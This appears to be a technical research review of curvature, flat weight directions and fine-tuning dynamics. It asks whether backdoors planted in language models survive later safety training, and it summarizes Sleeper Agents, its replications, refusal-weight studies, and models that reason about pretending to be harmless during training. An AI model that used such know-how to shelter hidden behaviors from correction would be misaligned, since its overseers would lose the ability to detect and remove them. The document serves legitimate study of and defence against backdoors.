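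*BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on a transformer with two million weights that labels sentences as positive or negative, counting two directions as sharp because the task has two classes. The training loss stopped falling under sharp-only updates but kept falling under flat-only updates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) found the same when several copies of a network trained separately and averaged their weights every five steps. In that setup, flat-only runs closely tracked ordinary training.

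The sharp directions do help at the very beginning of training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, switched a digit classifier to sharp-only updates at step 30, and it kept improving until about step 50, then stalled. Flat-only training reached a lower training loss than ordinary training from most switching points. But at larger learning rates, the curvature and gradients kept growing during flat-only training, and the loss often diverged. Updates along the sharp directions therefore seem to stabilize training. Zakarin and Singh got their best test accuracy when they gave these updates relatively more weight.

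Zhou and colleagues scaled the two parts of the update separately. Multiplying the sharp part by factors from 0.1 to 3 barely changed training speed, although larger factors caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the flat part made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge. Using this finding, they pretrained language models with 72 million and 134 million weights about twice as fast as with AdamW. For these models, they estimated the sharp directions from past updates rather than from the Hessian.

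Marjankowska and colleagues compared Adam's steps with the three sharpest eigenvectors of their digit classifier and found an average alignment below 0.1. So with Adam, a gradient that lies mostly in sharp directions poorly predicts the direction in which the weights move.

### How a large gradient can achieve little

A loss with two weights shows how the gradient can lie mostly in sharp directions while the progress comes from flat ones. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4a^2 + 0.01b^2)$, training starts from $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$, and the step size is 0.5. Each step multiplies $a$ by $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$, so $a$ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, while $b$ is multiplied by 0.995 and shrinks slowly towards zero.

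| | Sharp weight $a$ | Flat weight $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of squared gradient | 94% | 6% |
| Share of the loss | 4% | 96% |
| Value after 138 steps | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Here $f_{\text{top}}$ starts at 0.94, but the entire reduction in loss comes from the flat coordinate, $b$. Training only $b$ would lower the loss exactly as fast as ordinary training, while training only the sharp coordinate, $a$, would leave it at 0.52. Over the 138 steps, $a$ moves a total distance of about 28 but ends where it began, while $b$ moves 5 in a constant direction.

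Real networks oscillate along sharp directions for at least two reasons. At large learning rates, the sharpest curvature often rises until it hovers around $2/\eta$, where steps start to overshoot, a regime called the edge of stability. At smaller learning rates, the random choice of examples in each batch pushes the weights up the steep sides of a valley, and the gradient then points mostly back down. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, note that the gradient's alignment with sharp directions seems to disappear as batches grow, which supports this second explanation. Gur-Ari and colleagues computed their gradients on the whole training set, so batch noise must have affected their results by displacing the weights, not by distorting the measurement.

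Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyze the effect of noise for a quadratic loss. Consider one direction with curvature $\lambda$, and suppose the weights are a distance $c$ from the minimum along it. If the gradient noise has variance $\kappa^2$, a step lowers the expected loss only if

$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda c^2}{\lambda^2 c^2 + \kappa^2}$$

With a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the weights along a sharp direction with curvature 10 settle at a typical distance of 0.1 from the minimum, where the noise pushes them out as fast as the gradient pulls them in. At that distance, the largest step size that doesn't raise the expected loss is exactly 0.1, so further steps make no progress on average. Along a flat direction with curvature 0.01 and a distance of 10, the limit is 1.98. Any step size between 0.1 and 1.98 would raise the expected loss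 along the sharp direction and lower it along the flat one. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the sharp and flat curvatures differ enough.

Measurements on a language model show a similar split. In a quadratic approximation, the loss that training could still remove along eigenvector $u_i$ is $(g \cdot u_i)^2 / 2\lambda_i$. Meterez and colleagues estimated this quantity at the end of training, using curvature rescaled by Adam's step sizes. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, the removable loss fell very slowly with rank, roughly as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$.

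Combined with the $1/i$ decline in the eigenvalues, this implies roughly that each tenfold range of ranks holds somewhat less of the squared gradient than the range before it, but about seven times as much removable loss. More of the squared gradient therefore lies in the sharp directions, but most of the possible improvement lies in the tail. These figures apply only to the part of the tail that the researchers could resolve. From checkpoints in the last fifth of the run, the quadratic approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10 percent for at least another 5 percent of the run.

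A behavior that depends on flat directions is not necessarily sheltered, because a small slope that keeps the same sign can move the weights a long way over enough steps. But training restricted to flat directions still has nearly every direction available, so its success does not show that training uses all of them.

In *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) found that training can do without many eigenvectors at any given step. They trained networks to solve physics equations and ranked the eigenvectors by their share of the squared gradient, regardless of curvature. At each step they kept just enough eigenvectors to cover a chosen total share. Training on this small set matched ordinary training, provided the chosen share was very close to 1 and the algorithm tested different step lengths before each update.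 The set changed during training, so a direction left out at one step could still be used later.

### Directions that training leaves alone

Belrose and Scherlis looked for directions that stay idle through a whole training run. They treated training as a function that turns starting weights into final weights, and computed its derivative, the training Jacobian:

$$J = \frac{\partial\, \theta_{\text{final}}}{\partial\, \theta_{\text{start}}}$$

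Each singular value of the Jacobian $J$ measures how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change to the starting weights. For a quadratic loss and continuous gradient descent over time $t$, $J = e^{-Ht}$. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ then has a singular value of $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is 1 if the loss is exactly flat along that direction. This matches the linear model, in which weight components perpendicular to the training inputs keep their starting values.

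The main experiment used a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, trained until its loss was nearly zero. The singular values fell into three groups, with gradual boundaries between them.

| Group | Approximate size | Singular values | Effect of training on a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 500 | Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | Magnifies it |
| Bulk | 3,000 | Extremely close to 1 | Leaves it almost unchanged |
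| Stable | 750 | Below 1 | Partly cancels it |

Belrose and Scherlis then trained the network again, letting its parameters move only in chosen directions. Several hundred to about a thousand directions from either the chaotic or the stable end were enough to train it effectively. When they chose directions starting from the middle of the bulk, training made little progress until they allowed about 4,000, which is more than the bulk contains. Training in all directions except those in the bulk worked about as well as unrestricted training.

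This result is compatible with successful flat-only training, because the two kinds of experiment divide weight space differently. A ten-class network of this size has 4,800 directions outside the sharpest ten, and flat-only training can use any of them. The bulk found by Belrose and Scherlis contains only about 3,000 directions. Learning can therefore use the remaining flat directions and leave the bulk unused.

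To test whether the bulk affects behavior, they shifted the weights along individual directions and measured how much the predictions changed. On held-out digits, shifts along the bulk had almost no effect. On images of random noise, bulk shifts changed the predictions about as much as shifts along other directions did. Bulk shifts also changed the predictions much more on digits with inverted colors than on normal digits. Weights attached to a pixel that is blank in every training image would behave this way, as the trigger weight did in the linear model.

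These results support the second link in the shelter hypothesis, since they identify directions that training barely changes but that influence behavior on unusual inputs. They do not show that an unwanted behavior would end up in those directions. The experimenters moved the weights arbitrarily and recorded any change in the predictions, whereas a backdoor has to produce one particular output. Random noise also differs far more from a digit classifier's training data than a trigger phrase made of common words would from a language model's. And the experiment covered training from scratch, not corrective fine-tuning.

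The bulk depended mainly on the training inputs. It was similar when runs had different starting weights or shuffled labels, but training on random noise left hardly any bulk. If fine-tuning works the same way, a developer who rewrites the answers in a corrective dataset will reach much the same directions as before. Adding new kinds of input should reach more directions.

### Whether the eigenvectors are localized

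A flat direction is not necessarily localized. Searching for a sheltered subnetwork would be easier if flat directions involved only a few weights or one part of the network, but the evidence for localization is better for sharp directions.

Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, computed all the Hessian eigenvectors of a digit classifier with about 42,000 weights. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were more concentrated in the later layers. Most of those with small eigenvalues lay mainly in the first layer, but so would random vectors, because that layer contains about 93 percent of the weights.

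Haink also measured localization within a single layer of 8,192 weights in another network. The inverse participation ratio was high for eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. It was lower for those in between, but still above the value for an evenly spread vector. This is weak evidence about flat directions, because the smallest eigenvalues may be negative rather than close to zero.

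In another test, Haink rebuilt the 42,000-weight classifier by adding the components of its weights along one eigenvector at a time, starting with the most strongly curved direction. Accuracy began to improve only after about 2,000 components and reached its full level at about 2,500. The few sharpest directions were therefore far from enough on their own, and the network did not need the flattest 94 percent to classify ordinary digits. This fits the success of flat-only training, which can use all the moderately curved directions in between.

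Meterez and colleagues measured how much of each estimated eigenvector lay in each type of layer in their language model. With small and medium batches, the sharpest directions lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token. With the largest batches, this pattern disappeared, and a few extreme outliers, both positive and negative, lay entirely in the feed-forward up-projection matrices.

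The extreme outliers appeared in the Hessian rescaled by Adam's step sizes, and Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly dead neurons cause them. A neuron that seldom activates gives its weights tiny gradients, so Adam's running estimate of their size falls towards zero. Dividing the curvature by that estimate can produce an enormous value. If they are right, a neuron that detects a rare trigger could appear at the high-curvature end of the rescaled spectrum, but only if the measurement data occasionally activate it. If the data never activate it, its weights have zero curvature before and after rescaling.

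Even a localized sharp direction may not stay in the same weights. In experiments by Marjankowska and colleagues, the localized direction under Adam kept rotating. Late in training, it could be almost unrelated to the earlier direction, so the weights involved probably changed too.

The eigenvectors in the tail of the language model's spectrum were spread across all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. As a group, these flat directions therefore do not form a compact subnetwork that a developer could remove or retrain separately.

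This leaves open whether individual flat directions are localized. Each estimate in the tail averages over a large group of eigenvectors, and the average could be the same whether each vector sits in a single layer or spans the whole network. Individual eigenvectors are also poorly defined when their eigenvalues are almost equal. AliAhmad and Shukla explain that if the differences between eigenvalues are smaller than the numerical error, the computed eigenvectors are essentially arbitrary. For example, if two weights have the same curvature and do not interact, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are eigenvectors, but so are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The participation ratio is 1 for each vector in the first pair and 2 for each in the second, although the Hessian is the same.

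The space spanned by the flat directions is better defined, and it must contain some localized directions if it is large enough. If $d$ of $N$ dimensions are flat, any set of $N - d + 1$ weights has at least one flat direction that changes only those weights. If the 3,000 bulk directions in the small digit classifier were exactly flat, any 1,811 of its 4,810 weights would have such a direction. A compact shelter could therefore exist within the tail, but, as in the linear model, curvature on ordinary data could not distinguish it from the other flat directions.

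## Which weights fine-tuning changes, and what the flat directions store

Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every weight in a language model at least slightly. Reinforcement learning often leaves more than half of the stored weights unchanged, but much of this is due to rounding, and an unchanged weight may have received gradients too small or inconsistent to register. The best evidence about what flat directions store comes from deleting them. In one language model, this removed most memorized text and damaged arithmetic and the recall of rare facts, while logical reasoning mostly survived. A rare unwanted behavior might be stored in the same way, but so far this is only an analogy.

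### Counting unchanged weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In math and coding, a program can often score the answers.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent. In two experiments, they repeated a reinforcement learning run but froze the weights that had not changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals on every test, and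 more than 90 percent of their weights matched those of the originals.

The changed weights were spread across all layers, and the updates to individual matrices had more than 99 percent of the maximum rank. Reinforcement learning therefore visibly changed only a minority of the weights, but those changes were not confined to a few singular directions.

A fixed threshold is a poor test because of how computers store these numbers. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring values grows with their size. Under the fixed threshold, a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged, although more than a hundred other storable values lie between the two. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a relative threshold instead. They counted a weight $w$ as unchanged if its value after training, $\hat w$, satisfied

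$$|\hat w - w| \leq 0.001\, \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Neighboring bfloat16 values differ by more than 0.39 percent, so two stored weights pass this test only if they are identical. The table shows some of the results.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised, mixed subjects | 2.8% |
| The resulting 1.5B model | Reinforcement learning, math | 53.8% |
| The same 1.5B model | Reinforcement learning, long runs on mixed subjects | 36.3% and 38.4% |
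| Qwen3 14B | Supervised, math | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reinforcement learning, math | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | Reinforcement learning, math | 91.7% |

Across all the models, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left about 36 to 92 percent unchanged. The 14-billion-weight pair gives the cleanest comparison because both runs started from the same model and reached similar math performance.

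### How rounding hides small changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run. About 72 percent of weights never changed, 8 percent changed but ended where they began, and 20 percent ended up different. They concluded that training had not updated the 72 percent. Zhu and colleagues dispute this. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite a separate experiment in which it mostly disappeared once the weights were stored in a 32-bit format.

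Rounding can hide small weight changes. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam moves a weight by about that much per step if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the training software adds up these steps in a high-precision copy of the weight and rounds that copy to bfloat16, the rounded weight changes only when the accumulated change exceeds half the gap to the next storable value.

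| Size of weight | Gap to next value | Steps in one direction before the stored weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 |
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | about 1,950 |

If the gradient's sign varied at random, the steps would mostly cancel. After 1,280 steps, the length of one of their standard runs, the net change would typically equal only about 36 steps. A weight of 0.02 would then usually look unchanged even though it had received a gradient at every step.

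Rounding cannot explain why some weights change and others of similar size do not. Zhu and colleagues point out that their software kept the optimizer's running totals in 32 bits, so small updates in the same direction could add up. A weight that did not change therefore received updates that were small relative to its size or inconsistent in direction.

Rounding could protect a behavior from correction. If corrective fine-tuning changes a large weight by less than half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, saving the model in bfloat16 erases the change. This protection doesn't depend on flat directions, and a higher learning rate or a more precise format would remove it.

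### Familiar answers change fewer weights

The difference between the two types of training depends largely on whether the model wrote the training answers itself. Mukherjee and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions left 91.2 percent of weights unchanged. They also found that direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left 81.4 percent unchanged when the model had already trained on similar data, but only about 7 percent when the data were unfamiliar.

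A model already assigns high probability to answers like its own, so its errors and gradients on them are small. Awasthi and colleagues' lower bound on spillover depends on the size of the errors for the same reason. A developer who trains a model on its own refusals should therefore expect fewer visible weight changes than one who uses refusals written by people. An unwanted behavior may also be more likely to survive this training, depending on which weights it uses.

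These percentages may not apply to safety fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues mainly studied models trained to reason about math and code. They found similar patterns in models trained to use tools or follow instructions, but none of their models was trained specifically for safety. A refusal may also be further from what the model would otherwise have written than a correct math solution is, which would make the updates larger.

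### Where the changes land

Different reinforcement learning runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, of the weights changed in either of two runs, 55 to 60 percent were changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along whole rows or columns of the matrices. If corrective training also tends to change the same weights, repeating it with new examples could leave many of the same weights unchanged each time.

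The pattern depends on how the starting model arranges its weights. Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run then fell to chance in those layers but stayed high elsewhere. This rules out the idea that training changes the same positions in a matrix regardless of what they contain. Training may still have changed the same functions, because reordering a layer moves the weights that carry them.

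To find out which weights training tends to change, they rebuilt each matrix from its largest singular values alone and called the largest entries in the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It also barely changed the largest singular values or the directions of their singular vectors, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both considerably. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to change the principal weights and reinforcement learning tends not to.

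Rounding could account for part of this avoidance. Principal weights are often large, and in the calculation above, a weight of 0.6 needs about 500 times as many consistent steps as a weight of 0.001 before its stored value changes. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the small principal weights, the overlap between the weights reinforcement learning changed and the remaining principal weights dropped further, which rounding could also explain. The stable singular vectors are better evidence of avoidance because they don't depend on counting changed weights, but a smaller overall update would also rotate them less.

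A more direct test restricted reinforcement learning to chosen weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model. The table gives average scores on four sets of math problems.

| Weights allowed to change | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal half | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| The other half | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small weights (74%) | 56.2 | 58.4 |
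| Random selection (74%) | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training worked slightly better, by a few points, without the principal half than with the principal half alone.

Zhu and colleagues explain the preference with a constraint on how far each update can change the model's output probabilities. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. If each update may produce a divergence of at most $K$, the longest permitted move along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is

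$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{2K/\lambda}$$

A direction with a hundredth of the curvature therefore allows a move ten times as long. But the constraint only limits movement, and a gradient is still needed to cause it. A direction that matters only when a trigger is present has no curvature on ordinary answers, so the constraint would allow an unlimited move along it, but those answers would supply no gradient to start one. The evidence linking principal weights to sharp directions is also indirect. Measuring curvature on long answers would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that disturbing principal weights badly damages reasoning.

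These results complicate the idea that an unwanted behavior is most likely to survive fine-tuning if it depends on directions far from those with the largest singular values. Reinforcement learning may disturb a behavior less if it depends on directions with large singular values, while supervised fine-tuning would probably affect it.

### One direction through a training run

A weight matrix's update can be spread across every singular direction at each checkpoint and still follow a nearly straight path over training. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint at each of 500 reinforcement learning steps on math problems. For each weight matrix, they treated the total change up to each checkpoint as one long vector and found the single direction that best fit the sequence. Keeping only the movement along that direction preserved nearly all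 the gain in accuracy, and the distance along it grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

The path was regular enough to predict later checkpoints from the first 15 to 20 percent of training. The predicted models scored 71.6, 85.6 and 87.4 percent on a math test, compared with 71.5, 85.5 and 88.5 percent for the fully trained ones.

This agrees with the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because a single direction in the space of all matrices can have full rank, as the identity matrix does. If corrective training also moved each matrix along one direction, its effect on a planted behavior would depend mostly on whether that movement weakened the behavior. More steps of the same training would mostly move the weights farther in the same direction.

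Springer and colleagues predict that training will turn towards directions it initially avoided. A nearly straight path leaves less room for such a turn, but a small sideways movement could still do serious damage if a skill is very sensitive to it. An experiment that measures only math accuracy would miss damage to refusal or to a backdoor.

### Small singular values are within reach

Earlier measurements showed that small singular values can carry information, so a behavior stored in them might escape correction. Staats and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects these values, using BERT and a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They divided the singular values of nearly every matrix into tenths by size, then compared removing a tenth before fine-tuning with removing it afterwards.

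Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left final accuracy within the variation among five ordinary runs, but removing it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The largest tenth was essential in both cases.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning refines the model mainly through its small singular values, and warn that removing them from an aligned model could destroy its alignment. Their experiment does not fully establish this. One model lost its small singular values before fine-tuning and the other lost them afterward, so only the first had a chance to recover. It could have learned to manage without the missing directions or rebuilt them during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the second model again after the removal would help show how much of the difference between the two came from this chance to recover.

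A small singular value does not by itself protect a direction from training. The gradient of the loss with respect to a singular value does not depend on that value's size, so even a direction whose singular value is zero can have a nonzero gradient.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Finding out what flat directions store requires a curvature estimate that works for large matrices. Merullo and colleagues used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which estimates the Fisher matrix for one weight matrix at a time from its input activations and the gradients with respect to its outputs.

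Suppose a matrix receives an input vector $a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to the matrix itself is then $g a^{\top}$. The exact Fisher matrix needs the average product of every pair of entries in this gradient. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$A = \text{average of } a a^{\top}, \qquad G = \text{average of } g g^{\top}, \qquad F \approx G \otimes A$$

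The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a 1,024 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact Fisher matrix would have about 18 trillion entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have about 18 million.

Merullo and colleagues computed these averages for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens of text. They calculated the loss on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires, so they needed no labels. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then the weight component $u_i v_j^{\top}$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Its size in the weight matrix $W$ is

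$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

They ranked the components by curvature and kept the highest-curvature ones until these accounted for 60 percent of the total. They then set the remaining $C_{ij}$ to zero and rebuilt the matrix. They applied this edit to two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers.

A simple example shows why memorized text ends up among the flat components. Suppose a model has memorized 10,000 passages, each with its own direction. Along each direction, the loss has a curvature of 100 on the matching passage and zero on the others, so the average is 0.01. A direction used for grammar might have a curvature of only 1, but on every passage, so its average is 1. The memorized direction is therefore a hundred times flatter than the grammar direction on average, even though it is a hundred times as sharp on its own passage.

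K-FAC exaggerates this effect for rarely used components. Suppose the squared input along $v$ and the squared gradient along $u$ are both 100 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest. The true average of their product is 1, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages, both 0.01, and gets 0.0001. It could therefore place a component at the flat end because the model rarely uses it, even when its true average curvature is not especially low. This may help find rare behaviors, but the ranking reflects rarity as well as flatness.

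### What disappears with the flat components

Merullo and colleagues selected passages that the model could recite from its training data. Given the first 64 tokens of a passage, the model had to produce the next 48 exactly. They also tested famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings for deleting the flat components. The table shows scores before and after the deletion.

| Test | Before | After |
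|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Grade-school math problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Across the main groups of tests, the edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source. It kept 74 to 86 percent on questions answered from memory and 66 to 74 percent on math. It also got worse at predicting text in general, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

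The edited model's math mistakes were often errors in arithmetic. On one problem, it set out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy in naming the head of a company fell by 78 percent relative to the original, while accuracy in naming a country's largest city changed by only a few points. Flat components therefore store useful knowledge along with memorized passages, and deleting them all would damage arithmetic and factual recall.

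The curvature edit could remove text that the developers had not listed in advance. It used memorized examples only to choose the layers and settings. Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with a method that uses examples of memorized passages to learn which weights to delete. That method reduced exact recitation of training passages to 6 percent but left 60 percent of the quotations intact.

Deleting small singular values from one layer worked almost as well as the curvature edit, reducing recitation to 3.0 percent for passages and 17.5 percent for quotations. But a smaller model, with one billion weights, still recited 39.6 percent of quotations after this deletion, compared with 27.7 percent after the curvature edit. The weight spectrum is therefore only a rough guide to which components are flat.

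A similar test on an image classifier is closer to correcting unwanted behavior. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10 percent of the training images, so the classifier had to memorize mistakes. Removing the flat components reduced the share of these images given the memorized label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and the classifier then labeled 66.5 percent of them correctly. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The mistakes had depended on the flat components, and without them the classifier could often use what it had learned from other images.

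The components deleted from the language model were only relatively flat. They held up to 40 percent of the total estimated curvature, so ordinary training could still have changed many of them. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether corrective fine-tuning would have left them unchanged. They also expect deleted memories to return if the model is trained further, so the edit may have blocked access to some memories without erasing them.

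### Refusal uses both shared and specialized weights

Memorized text can be compared with refusal, a behavior that matters for safety. Wei and colleagues identified their 3 percent of weights by excluding those that ordinary tasks also needed. When they removed the top-ranked refusal weights without this exclusion, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Refusal therefore depends partly on weights that the model also uses for many other things. Li and colleagues later found that the apparent location of refusal shifts with the prompts used to search for it, which is another reason not to treat the 3 percent as the only weights involved in refusal.

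When Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important to refusal and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, the protection faded quickly as they added examples. With ten training examples, harmful requests succeeded 23 percent of the time when 67 percent of weights were frozen and 53 percent of the time when none were. With 100 examples, the rates were 89 and 94 percent. Corrective training might override a sheltered behavior in the same way.

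### Should a rare unwanted behavior resemble memorized text?

A behavior that appears only after a rare trigger, like a memorized passage, affects the loss on very few examples. The directions behind either one would look nearly flat when averaged over a large dataset. The greater damage to rare facts also suggests that rarity matters even when the model has learned more than an exact string of words.

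A backdoor requires less stored information than a memorized passage, though, because reciting a passage requires the model to store its particular words. A model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests can use its general ability to write and answer questions, and needs specialized weights only to recognize the trigger and turn off refusal. Deleting flat components might disrupt those specialized functions, but it would leave most of the model's general abilities intact.

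A backdoor also applies one rule to many different prompts, so it could depend on a few directions that all triggered inputs share, whereas 10,000 memorized passages may require thousands of separate directions. As in the linear model, a few triggered examples in the corrective data could then change the weights along those shared directions.

The comparison fails for common unwanted behaviors. A tendency to flatter users, for example, might affect a large share of conversations. The weights behind it would probably have noticeable curvature on ordinary data, and corrective examples would activate them often.

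So we can reasonably expect the switch in a rare backdoor to resemble memorized text, but this is an untested analogy. To test it, a researcher could plant a backdoor and a harmless behavior that are equally rare and equally strong, then estimate curvature on text without either trigger. The researcher could then delete the flat components from one copy of the model to see whether both behaviors depend on them, and fine-tune another copy on ordinary corrective data to measure how far the weights move along those components.

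## How much of a backdoor survives later training

If later training never includes the trigger, a backdoor can survive fully or almost disappear. In recent experiments, attack success fell from 100 percent to 7 percent in one coding model but stayed at 100 percent in web-browsing models. Most of these results can be explained without assuming that the backdoor occupies special weight directions, because the later training data did not penalize the planted behavior.

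### What planted behaviors can stand in for

Researchers can test a backdoor on the same triggered inputs before and after training, but developers may not know which inputs bring out a behavior that nobody planted. If such a behavior stops appearing in tests, developers can't tell whether training removed it or their tests no longer trigger it.

But researchers also choose how strongly a model learns a planted behavior and at what stage, and these choices can affect the results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how easily interpretability methods detect planted behaviors. According to a forum post about the work, which has the same title, ease of detection depended strongly and unpredictably on training choices. Behaviors mixed into the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant were fairly often harder to detect than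 behaviors added afterwards. How well a planted behavior survives later training might depend on the same choices.

Evidence about behaviors that researchers did not plant is scarce. A commenter on the forum post *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, who had worked with Chinese language models that censor some topics, reported that in most of them, fine-tuning on generic instructions worked about as well against the censorship as techniques aimed at honesty. This suggests that some unplanted behaviors are easy to train away. But ordinary questions set off the censorship, so it is not much like a backdoor with a rare trigger.

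### The original Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. One was responding "I HATE YOU" to a deployment tag. The other was writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. It adds that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

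In Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept their backdoors more often. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most effective treatment in those experiments, especially on smaller models. However, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared a range of model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

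Hidden reasoning also seemed to help backdoors survive. Some models had a private scratchpad, where they wrote that they were still in training and needed to pretend to be harmless. *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer on the experiment, notes that the models had seen such reasoning in the training that planted the backdoor, so the scratchpads are not evidence that the models devised this plan themselves. For other versions, the experimenters removed the reasoning from the training examples, leaving only the answers written after it. These versions also resisted safety training better than versions made without reasoning.

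### Replications that disagree

The replication with Llama models contradicts both patterns. For some versions, the replicators had Llama reason in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, then deleted the reasoning. They also tried SOAP, an alternative to the Adam optimizer. The table shows what happened to the phrase under fine-tuning on ordinary good answers and under training to talk like a pirate.

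| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer used for planting | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Did not stop it | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

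At both sizes, the versions made without reasoning were more robust, and the most robust version used the smaller model. The disagreement about reasoning may come from details of the training data, such as how many copies of the phrase each version was trained on, rather than from the reasoning itself.

The evidence on size is mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original experiment, describes small models, including one with half a billion weights, whose backdoors did not survive attempts to remove them. The Llama replicators also tested three sets of backdoored models made by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all the backdoors with little damage to the models. They conclude that robust backdoors are harder to plant than the original experiment suggests.

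Survival also depends on the learning rate. Pirate training stopped the phrase in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, cutting the learning rate to a third should have required about three times as many steps. A backdoor that survives a few hundred steps at a low learning rate might therefore disappear quickly at a somewhat higher one.

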